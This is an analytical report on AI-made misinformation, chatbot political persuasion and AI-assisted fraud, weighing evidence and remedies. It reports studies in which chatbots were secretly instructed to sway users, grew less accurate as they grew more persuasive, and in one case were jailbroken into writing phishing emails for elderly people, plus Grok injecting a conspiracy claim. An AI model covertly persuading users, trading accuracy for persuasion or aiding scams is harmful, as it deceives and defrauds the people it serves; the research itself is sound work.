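Monitoring accounts may limit misinformation more than refusing single requests does. Ahmed reports that in October 2026 OpenAI stopped an effort by Iranian operatives to place almost 100 false news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. According to Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations, the stories seemed so authentic that legitimate outlets published them.

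A single request for a news story would have looked ordinary, and each editor saw a pitch from one plausible freelancer. OpenAI could connect all seven reporters to the same operation, which no editor could easily have done.

This is good evidence that a provider can find and interrupt a campaign, but not that doing so reduces misinformation overall. OpenAI can't count the operations it missed, and the Iranians could continue with an open-weight model or hire people to write the stories. At $300 a story, 100 stories would cost $30,000, a small sum for a government. The operatives couldn't easily build their own readership, so they relied on that of real newspapers. An editor who insists on a video call with new contributors, or checks their earlier work with another editor, makes this harder whether a person or an AI wrote the article.

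### Remedies and their measured effects

Among remedies aimed at voters, **prebunking** has some of the clearest experimental support. It means explaining why a false claim is wrong before people come across it. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested it on 5,432 registered voters in the last days before the 2024 presidential election (*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, 2026).

The voters either read an AI-written article or talked with a chatbot. The treatment group's material refuted rumours about voter fraud or errors in the voter rolls, while the control group's covered other voting topics. Everyone then read two real articles that made the false claims, for example that several thousand non-citizens had voted in Nevada in 2020. Those who had seen the refutation were less confident in the rumours, both immediately and in mid-November, when 4,385 of the participants answered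 again. They were also less confident in rumours that their material hadn't covered.

Trust in elections also rose before the vote, but the full increase didn't last past it. Linegar and colleagues think this may be because people trust elections more once their own side has won. The article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, although only a tenth of the participants were assigned an article, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. An election office could therefore post a short page instead of offering a chatbot, though the experiment can't show how many voters would read it unprompted.

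Prebunking also works on rumours of any origin, while AI labels apply only to AI content. The slowed-down video of Harris, for example, would need no AI label. If one fake in eight is AI-made, as in the 2024 count, perfect labelling would leave the other seven unmarked, and some viewers might trust them more for lacking a label. Actual labelling is far from perfect, since the Wesleyan Media Project found in September that 69% of the AI ads it had identified, which accounted for 78% of the spending, had no AI disclaimer. That figure measures how often campaigns use labels, and is little evidence of whether labels change the minds of viewers who see them.

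California's AI Transparency Act tries to make labelling more reliable by requiring AI companies to attach **provenance data**, a record of where a file came from, to the images they generate, and to offer the public free tools for detecting AI-made media. Before the law took effect, the Brennan Center asked chatbots whether its fake images were authentic, and most got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves. Ahmed reports that they still failed in a test after the law took effect. The test shows that people shouldn't rely on chatbots to identify fakes, but it doesn't show that the law's main mechanism fails, because the chatbots were guessing, whereas a dedicated tool reads the provenance data.

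Social media platforms are in a better position than AI companies to limit how far a fake spreads, including one made without AI. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* notes that most platforms have disclosure rules for political adverts. But to judge how well moderation works, outsiders would need records held mostly by the platforms, showing how many people saw each fake before a platform labelled or removed it and how far similar fakes spread when the platform did neither.

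There are strong reasons to support election officials, but the effect of doing so has not been measured either. Officials know the correct dates and rules, and they can contradict a rumour about their own polling places with some authority. Drawing on a meeting of researchers, Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that officials have too little contact with AI companies and often lack the time or skills to use AI tools. Better funding and a direct contact at each company seem sensible, but they should come with a test of whether voters in better-supported counties are less likely to believe false claims.

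Correcting chatbots' wrong answers about voting is clearly a job for developers, because the model itself produces the falsehood. Bode and Groome describe an audit in which AI tools were right about 92% to 95% of the time on most questions about voting times, places and eligibility, with lower accuracy in Spanish. Only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information on the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one such question, roughly four to six adults in every 1,000 would have received a wrong answer. This share is small but could grow quickly as more people use chatbots. Developers can fix the problem by making the model more accurate or having it refer voters to their election office, and neither requires guessing anyone's intentions.

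### Dismissing what is real

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence. If a recording shows a candidate taking a bribe, the candidate can claim it was made with AI. Researchers call this advantage the **liar's dividend**. Kapoor and Narayanan count it among the real dangers of AI-generated media and exclude it from their argument about misinformation. Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford's law and AI initiative, told Axios that it worries him more than people being fooled by fakes. The counts of fakes from 2024 and 2026 can't test his judgment, because a politician who denies a real video doesn't add a fake to any database.

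The number of fakes matters little when politicians dismiss real evidence as fake. A politician needs only one or two famous fakes to make that excuse plausible, and the ads showing Talarico could be enough even for viewers who knew they were synthetic. Making one company's image tool refuse election requests won't make the excuse implausible while other tools still work.

Some defences against fakes could make the excuse more useful. Ahmed advises voters to be sceptical of any photo or clip about voting that has no clear source. This is reasonable advice, but a witness's footage of real wrongdoing at a polling place may also lack a clear source at first. Kreps suggested to Axios that people who tire of checking may come to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. The witness would then need to prove the footage is real, for example with an original file that has an intact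 record of when and where the camera made it, or through a local reporter who can confirm the event with other people who were there.

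## Whether more persuasive chatbots change the answer on misinformation

A chatbot can ask people why they doubt a claim and offer evidence against their doubts, which a fake clip can't do. This ability is the main challenge to Kapoor and Narayanan's view that demand limits misinformation, which rests on their expectation that people mostly accept what fits their existing opinions. If conversation also persuades people who disagree, the 2024 elections may be a poor guide to later ones.

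### Experiments on policies and candidates

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest test of this. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Three experiments produced 76,977 responses, covering 707 issues and 19 models. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points, or 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at first. Among participants recontacted a month after talking to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

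Other participants only read a 200-word message that one of the models had written. Conversation moved people 2.9 points (41%) more than the message for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) more for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Conversation probably helps, but much of the effect seems to come from getting someone to read a well-argued case at all, which many voters, unlike paid participants, won't do.

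In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly matched people with a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Waldron (2026) reports the results in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Among more than 2,300 Americans, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional adverts in earlier elections. The chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

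About one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. The smaller American shifts fit Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation that polarised voters are hard to persuade, but the Canadian and Polish results are difficult to explain if people accept only what they already want to believe.

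Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. They had also agreed to the conversation, which matters more for judging what would happen in an election.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared ways of making a chatbot more persuasive, including using a larger model and post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from its main body of text. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one.

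| Change | Added persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation, with the same post-training | 1.8 points | Higher in larger models |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 points | Fell by 12.5 points |
| A reward model choosing replies for open-weight Llama models | 2.3 points | Fell by 2.2 points |
| Training the same Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 points, which could be chance | Rose by 4.9 points |
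| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | Fell from 78% to 62% for GPT-4o's March 2025 version |

With the reward model, a small Llama model that could run on a laptop moved people by about 9 points, up from about 6, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Giving chatbots information about the person they were talking to added only 0.4 points, so these experiments offer little support for the fear that AI will win votes by tailoring arguments to each voter.

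The most persuasive chatbots made the most checkable claims. Overall, 81% of checkable claims were accurate, but chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at first. The chatbots would make about 22 checkable claims in such a conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate. Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots were much less persuasive without facts, and that those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries studied.

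The false claims may add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, suspects that chatbots make false claims because they run out of true ones when pushed to provide more and more facts. If so, removing the false claims would make chatbots more accurate without making them much less persuasive. Rand also warns that a chatbot can mislead people with accurate claims by leaving others out.

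### Debaters and fundraisers

Later experiments compared AI with people who persuade others professionally or competitively. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and AI models moved them 4.6 points further.

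The AI's advantage came from writing longer replies faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. For a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions of practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, the two sides tied.

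The researchers then had AI models and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm try to persuade people to give real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective, which suggests that AI persuasion can change behaviour as well as questionnaire answers. Here too, the researchers had arranged the conversations.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

The best evidence on what happens without that arrangement comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

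- One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally.
- A control group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- A third group also kept the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The open conversation changed whether about 21 people in 100 supported a payment of $1,500 a month. The hidden persuasion changed about one in 100, too few to distinguish from zero.

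One reason is that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the first group had heard anything about it from their chatbot. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested economic questions, but by the end 40% of the first group still hadn't encountered the subject.

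Rarity explains only part of the difference, since the estimated effect on people who got the argument was just 0.068. A typical hidden attempt contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot told to favour it. Opinion moved by 0.168, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. The chatbot could evidently persuade people who were willing to discuss the subject.

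Users whose chatbot had hidden instructions rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they did not send measurably fewer messages during the experiment. A company that made its chatbot argue harder would probably persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

The experiment covered one subject that few Americans have strong views on, which should have made persuasion easier. But Velez and colleagues used only written instructions, not the post-training that made chatbots more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' work, so a determined company might achieve more. Velez and colleagues accept that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

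These results weaken only part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. Conversation with a chatbot can persuade people who disagree, which a fake clip often can't, but people's interests still determine whether they have the conversation.

### Voters who ask

Few voters seem to start such conversations. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 American adults Pew Research Center surveyed in October 2026 said they were asking chatbots for election information. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026) reports that the share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people. It also reports that, of those who used chatbots this way, 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked whether something they had heard was accurate, and 40% asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote.

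That last group is about 3% of all adults. If every chatbot promoted the same candidate and changed the voting intention of one in 25 people in that group, the American rate in Lin and colleagues' experiment, about 13 in every 10,000 adults would change their minds. That could decide a very close race but not most races. The number would grow if more people asked, or if chatbots also persuaded people who came only for facts.

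Requests for advice also appear to be rare in records of conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. In that analysis, 0.51% of conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, users asked for a voting recommendation. This doesn't contradict the survey, because someone who asks for advice once may have hundreds of other conversations. In research described by Bode and Groome, political questions made up between 5% and 18% of queries in two collections of conversations, one from Grok and one from ChatGPT, and most of them were requests for facts.

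### Correcting false beliefs

The same persuasive ability can make people better informed. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Waldron describes another study in which the effect held even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments seem to matter more than trust in machines.

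The survey suggests that many voters want this kind of help, since more of them used a chatbot to check a claim than to decide their vote. But people who check a rumour may already doubt it, and committed believers may never ask. Most of the evidence on correction comes from people recruited by researchers to have the conversation, so correction probably has a smaller effect in ordinary use too.

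A reputation for bias would make it harder for an honest chatbot to correct people's misconceptions. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue against people's misconceptions about economics, and found that it persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2026). The same distrust can therefore also protect people from a manipulative chatbot.

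### Which remedies reach the persuasion

Capability thresholds for the largest models would miss much of this risk. A tenfold increase in training computation increased persuasiveness less than adding the reward model to a small open-weight Llama model did. In 2025 the reward-model method still depended on a leading company, because Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI could have refused to let a propagandist do the same. A propagandist could probably now use an open-weight model instead. Collecting tens of thousands of conversations, and measuring how each one changed the person's opinion, would still be difficult for one person but not for a government.

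Developers could train their models to refuse all political persuasion, but those models couldn't easily argue someone out of a conspiracy theory and would turn away a student preparing for a debate. Training for accuracy looks more promising. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, training Llama models to imitate selected conversations made them more accurate without making them noticeably more persuasive.

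Rules for providers and outside audits suit the risk that a popular assistant favours one side, because a few companies run most of the assistants people use. The company may be responsible for the bias, so it can't be the only one checking. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball. That was easy to spot, but Velez and colleagues argue that subtler persuasion must also appear in a chatbot's answers. Auditors can therefore look for a political shift by sending the same questions every week. They would have to test each company's models separately, since Chen, Kalla and Le found that persuasiveness differed between companies' models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). They would also need accounts with realistic histories, in case a chatbot treats some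 users differently.

Auditors should look for omissions as well as errors. Lee reports that an audit by the States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, found no factual errors in ChatGPT's answers to voters in 2026. But ChatGPT didn't list the candidates in its answers to 88.9% of questions about candidates for governor. A company could help one candidate by leaving out the others, though the omissions in this audit aren't evidence of political bias.

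### Coordinated AI personas

Audits of popular assistants would not catch propagandists who run their own models behind fake social media accounts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder and colleagues warn that one operator could control many AI personas that remember past conversations, join online communities and coordinate what they post. These personas could make a fringe opinion look widely shared.

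This would get around the main obstacle in Velez and colleagues' experiment, because the personas would go to places where people already discuss politics. They would also influence people partly by appearing to agree with one another, which experiments with a single chatbot don't measure. The warning describes a plausible danger but doesn't establish how many votes such a campaign would change.

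AI personas that pretend to be human would have to give up some of AI's advantage, because an account that posts 300 well-sourced words within a second looks suspicious. At human length and speed, the AI did no better than coached debaters. But one operator could run hundreds of personas that argue about as well as elite debaters, and very few propagandists can hire that many elite debaters.

Social media platforms are best placed to act, since they can see which accounts were created together, post at related times or repeatedly support one another. They could also charge a small fee or check identity before an account can reach many people, as Anderljung and Hazell suggested for propaganda in general. But identity checks would put off some people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a government employee reporting wrongdoing. A platform might therefore start by limiting how widely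 new and unverified accounts can spread political posts.

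## Who can stop fraud at the lowest cost

A scammer who has persuaded someone still has to get paid, and the payment normally passes through at least two banks. This gives a society more chances to stop fraud than to stop political persuasion, and it means somebody usually counts the losses.

### The five steps of a scam

Most scams go through the same five steps, from finding a target to moving the stolen money out of reach.

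| Step | What AI changes | Who can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Searches public profiles for jobs, contacts and interests | Employers and individuals, by publishing less |
| Making contact | Writes tailored messages in almost any language | Email providers, phone companies, platforms that sell adverts |
| Building trust | Imitates faces and voices, and keeps many conversations going | The target, by calling back on a known number |
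| Getting the payment | Little, apart from making the request more convincing | The target's employer and bank |
| Moving the money | Helps to fake identity checks for new accounts | The receiving bank, cryptocurrency exchanges, police |

AI mainly makes the first three steps cheaper. The last two still depend on accounts that banks and exchanges can monitor, whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

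### The Arup video call

In January 2024 criminals stole about $25.6 million from Arup, an engineering firm. The South China Morning Post reports that an employee in the Hong Kong finance department received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. He was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but then joined a video call with people he took to be the chief financial officer and other staff. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that everyone else on the call was fake and that the criminals had used video and audio from YouTube. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Dezeen reports that he discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters.

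The deepfakes probably made a difference, since seeing familiar colleagues reassured him. But routine controls could have stopped the fraud at six points:

1. When the message arrived, a company rule could have told staff to report any request for a secret payment.
2. After the call, the employee could have phoned the chief financial officer on the number in the company directory.
3. The payment system could have required approval from a second person who hadn't been on the call.
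4. Someone could have checked the five accounts against a list of Arup's existing suppliers.
5. Arup's bank could have held the first transfer to an unfamiliar account. Even a day's delay would have given him time to contact headquarters before he sent most of the money.
6. The receiving banks could have questioned deposits that averaged $1.7 million each and frozen the accounts.

None of these controls requires anyone to recognise a deepfake. Arup declined to give details while police investigated, so it isn't clear which of them the company already had.

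British figures do not show a surge in this kind of fraud. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, puts losses to criminals posing as a company's boss at £5.6 million in 2025, down 53% from 2024. But that total covers only 197 cases, and a single loss the size of Arup's would have more than quadrupled it.

### Phishing, cloned voices and long conversations

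Fredrik Heiding and colleagues have tested AI-written phishing emails on people several times. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that emails written by AI alone did better than generic scam emails but much worse than those written by people following expert rules. A follow-up, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), found that AI had caught up.

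| Type of email | Share who clicked, 2023 | Share who clicked, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic scam email | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Written by people with expertise | 69–79% | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

In the 2024 test, an automated tool first searched the internet for information about each target, and what it found was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. With 101 participants across the four groups, a two-point gap is not meaningful, but the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to dismiss.

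The AI emails were no better than an expert's, but they are available to criminals who don't have time to research each target. At these rates, such a criminal would once have got 120 clicks by sending the generic email to 1,000 people, and can now get 540 by sending tailored ones. A click alone doesn't complete a theft, though. In the phishing campaign of April 2026, for instance, the employee still had to type in a code.

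*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a third experiment, carried out with Reuters the same year. The researchers recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California for a study of email behaviour. They sent each person one to three emails written by chatbots, each with a unique link to track clicks. About 11% of the volunteers clicked. Meta AI had written one of the emails without refusing or giving a warning, although the malicious purpose was explicit in the request.

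The lower rate doesn't show that older people are more careful, because the researchers used shared email templates instead of tailoring emails to each recipient. The experiment shows that the chatbots' safeguards were weak and that the resulting emails fooled some people. It can't show how much the chatbots added to what scammers could already do, because it included no human-written emails for comparison.

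Cloned voices are also convincing. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested listeners on recordings of real and cloned voices. Listeners judged a clone to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. A frightened parent on a bad phone line would probably do worse, so advice to listen for a fake voice is much less useful than advice to hang up and call back.

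The newest worry is long conversations, in which a scammer spends weeks befriending someone before suggesting an investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared an AI with human operators in text conversations lasting a week. At the end, 46% of the people talking to the AI complied with a harmless request, versus 18% of those talking to a human. Commercial safety filters flagged none of the scam dialogues, probably because friendly conversation isn't suspicious until the scammer asks for money.

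### How much fraud involves AI

The losses Americans reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) also counts AI-related complaints separately for the first time.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
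| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

Arup's loss was nearly as large as all the AI-related losses that American businesses reported for 2025 from business email compromise, the category that includes Arup's kind of fraud. Scams in which a relative seems to call in distress, the best-known use of voice cloning, accounted for just over $5 million.

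These figures are a poor guide to how much fraud AI causes. The FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI. As the FBI acknowledges, the count misses the many victims who never learn that a chatbot wrote the messages. It can also include fraud committed without AI, since someone who lost money to a fake company promising profits from "AI trading" would mention AI in the complaint. The uplift share depends on whether a human-written message would have worked as well, which victims can't know even when the scammer did use AI.

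News coverage can easily turn a rise in fraud into a story about AI. In 2025, British banks recorded £576.4 million in losses from **authorised push payment fraud**, in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves. That was 19% more than in 2024. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reported the increase and quoted UK Finance's view that AI had lowered the barrier to entry for criminals.

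But UK Finance counts a scam in the year when the bank closes the case. Investment scams accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase, and their victims can take 18 months to realise they were scammed, so many of the scams counted in 2025 began earlier. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the British payments regulator, dated each scam by when the victim paid. On that basis, losses on ordinary domestic transfers were about 21% lower in the year from October 2024 than in 2023. Frontier Economics couldn't yet judge the trend in investment scams, because victims hadn't reported enough of them. AI may well have made scammers more effective over this period, but the headline figure isn't evidence that it did.

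Payment firms have a less dramatic impression of fraud. They think it is becoming more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally, and they still attribute most of it to criminals manipulating people, according to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026).

### Scam compounds

The largest losses come from an organised industry. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, over a third of all losses reported to the FBI. The FBI attributes these scams largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia, which hold trafficked people in guarded compounds and force them to carry on the conversations with targets.

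A typical scam starts with a text message, an advert or a match on a dating app. The scammer moves the conversation to a messaging service, introduces the target to a fake investment platform, and shows them invented profits to get them to put in more money. When the target tries to withdraw it, the scammer demands taxes and fees.

These operations grew large by using forced labour, which shows that criminals could hold huge numbers of long conversations without AI. AI could make those conversations even cheaper. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* estimates, from interviews with 145 insiders, that 87% of the work in such operations is structured conversation that a language model could take over. If that happens, closing a compound may achieve less, because its owners could run the same scams with a few people in a rented flat. For now, though, police can find a compound because it is a building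 with managers, electricity and an internet connection.

American prosecutors have set up a strike force to pursue the leaders of scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Burma and to cut off the American internet services they use. In another operation, called Level Up, the FBI looks for people who are being scammed and warns them. It reached 3,780 people in 2025, and 78% didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. The estimate depends on guessing how much more they would have paid, but some cases are clear, such as that of a woman who was about to sell her house to invest $500,000.

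### Delaying and recalling payments

Since October 2024, British rules have also let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. A delay helps against frauds that rely on urgency or impersonation, as the Arup fraud did, because one phone call to the real boss or solicitor is enough to expose them.

British banks have done best against fraud in which a criminal redirects a payment meant for a real person or company. Most banks now check whether the name on an account matches the name the customer typed. Redirected payments made up just under a quarter of push payment losses in 2025, down from more than half in 2020, according to UK Finance. Losses to scams in which victims pay the person they mean to pay, such as a fake investment adviser, rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. A name check can't catch these scams, and a victim who trusts the adviser will usually ignore a warning.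 Romance scam victims make almost ten payments on average, often starting with small ones that look normal.

In these cases somebody has to change the victim's mind. Some British banks have specialist teams for this, and one scheme trains branch staff to call the police when a customer seems to be falling for a scam. In 2025 the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and prevented £58.8 million in losses, or about £4,900 a call.

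Once a victim has sent the money, speed matters most. The FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases in 2025, and they froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved. This 58% success rate covers only the cases the FBI took up, and the frozen money equals about 3% of all reported losses.

Freezing an account can also protect the next victim. In March 2025 an elderly person in Missouri who was buying a property sent $1.3 million to a criminal's account after getting an email that seemed to come from the title company. The FBI had the account frozen. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank now knew about the account and alerted the sending bank in time to recall the money. The account's owner was the victim of another scam, and the criminals had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

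### Making both banks pay

For years, some British banks had more reason than others to take such precautions. Only some had voluntarily agreed to refund victims, and a bank that held a criminal's account bore little of the cost. Since October 2024 banks have had to refund most victims of push payment fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half.

Making the receiving bank pay half was the bigger change. In 2023 the banks with the worst records received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as those with the best. After the rule took effect, the five worst cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23%. Chance is unlikely to explain falls of more than half at all five, although banks with unusually bad figures one year tend to improve the next through chance alone. One firm told Frontier Economics that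 the rule was "the main driver" of its new spending on fraud controls, which included holding risky payments and using machine learning to spot suspicious ones.

Frontier Economics estimates that losses fell by £73 million a year and that banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. This calculation excludes refunds because they move a loss from a customer to a bank without removing it.

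The rule covered the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected group of banks to compare with, and Frontier Economics can't say how much of the fall the rule caused. Some fraud also moved to payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses on those payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise, the saving would be £34 million rather than £73 million, which is less than banks spent. That is a pessimistic assumption, and the £39 million and £73 million figures use different dating methods. But fraud might have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, in which case the saving is larger than £73 million. There were also about 34,800 fewer scams a year, which matters because being deceived hurts people even when they get their money back.

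### Whether refunds make customers careless

Customers may take less care if they expect the bank to refund them. To discourage this, the British rule lets a bank refuse a claim if the customer ignored warnings or otherwise fell below a required standard of care, and lets it deduct up to £100 from each refund. The bank can't do either to customers it considers vulnerable.

The regulator has seen no sign of people becoming significantly less cautious. Banks repaid 88% of eligible losses in the first 18 months and refused 3% of claims for lack of care, according to PSR (2026). The refusal rate is weak evidence by itself, because banks told Frontier Economics that they find it hard to prove carelessness even when they suspect it. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims for carelessness, while others refused none.

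The number of scam payments is more informative. It fell from about 39,600 a month in 2023 to 34,700 a month after the rule took effect, whereas widespread carelessness should have raised it. The number rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in scams involving smaller sums, such as fake online sales. Carelessness seems most likely in these scams, since a buyer may risk buying a suspiciously cheap phone if the bank will refund the price.

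A simpler explanation for the lack of an effect is that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so most could not have become less careful because of it. The question will need another look if awareness grows. Even then, someone sending their savings to a supposed fiancé believes the relationship is real, so a refund rule probably doesn't affect the decision.

### Singapore, Australia and the companies that carry scams

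Singapore and Australia make a company pay only if it failed to do something it should have done. IMDA's *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)* explains that in Singapore the bank is first in line to bear the loss because it holds the money, followed by the phone company that carried the scam message, and then the customer.

| | Britain | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
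| Scams covered | Domestic payments that criminals trick consumers into making | Phishing through fake links that lets criminals take money from an account | Scams of most kinds that involve regulated companies |
| Who pays | Sending and receiving banks, half each | The bank if it broke a duty, otherwise the phone company if it did | Any regulated company that broke a duty |
| When the customer bears the loss | The customer took too little care, or the rule doesn't cover the payment | The bank and the phone company both did their duty | No regulated company broke a duty |

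Neither Britain's rule nor Singapore's would have entitled Arup to a refund. Arup is too large to qualify under Britain's rule, and Singapore's doesn't cover payments that the victim makes itself. This seems reasonable, since a company with more than 18,000 employees can arrange a second approval more cheaply than its bank can investigate each transfer.

Singapore's framework gives companies a clear list of duties and customers a strong reason to be careful. But a customer can still lose everything when every company has followed the rules. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework started in December 2024. By February 2026, a member of parliament was asking whether banks should bear more responsibility for transfers that go through within seconds (Mondo Visione, *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework*, 2026).

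Police in Singapore recorded 37,308 scam cases in 2025, 27.6% fewer than in 2024, and losses fell by 17.9% to S$913.1 million, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Cases fell by another 14.4% in the first half of 2026. However, cases of criminals posing as government officials more than doubled in 2025. The shared-responsibility framework can't account for much of the overall decline, because it covers only one kind of phishing and several other measures began around the same time.

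Duties on online platforms may have done more. More than 80% of Singapore's scams in 2025 began on platforms such as Facebook and the marketplace Carousell. A law on online criminal harms lets the government designate platforms and require them to act against scams. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) reports that scams on the platforms it designated in 2024 fell by 36.5% in 2025, while scams overall fell by 27.6%. The difference is encouraging, but the government presumably chose platforms with severe problems, which had more room to improve. The government has since issued directives to Apple, Google and Meta about impersonation, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Scammers are adapting, for instance by paying people for Carousell accounts that have already passed an identity check.

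Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The law requires companies in designated industries to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, with fines of about A$50 million for serious failures. Banks, phone companies and digital platforms are due to be covered first. The framework is too new for an evaluation like Britain's. Reported losses in Australia had already dropped by about a quarter in 2024, so a further fall wouldn't be enough to show that the law works.

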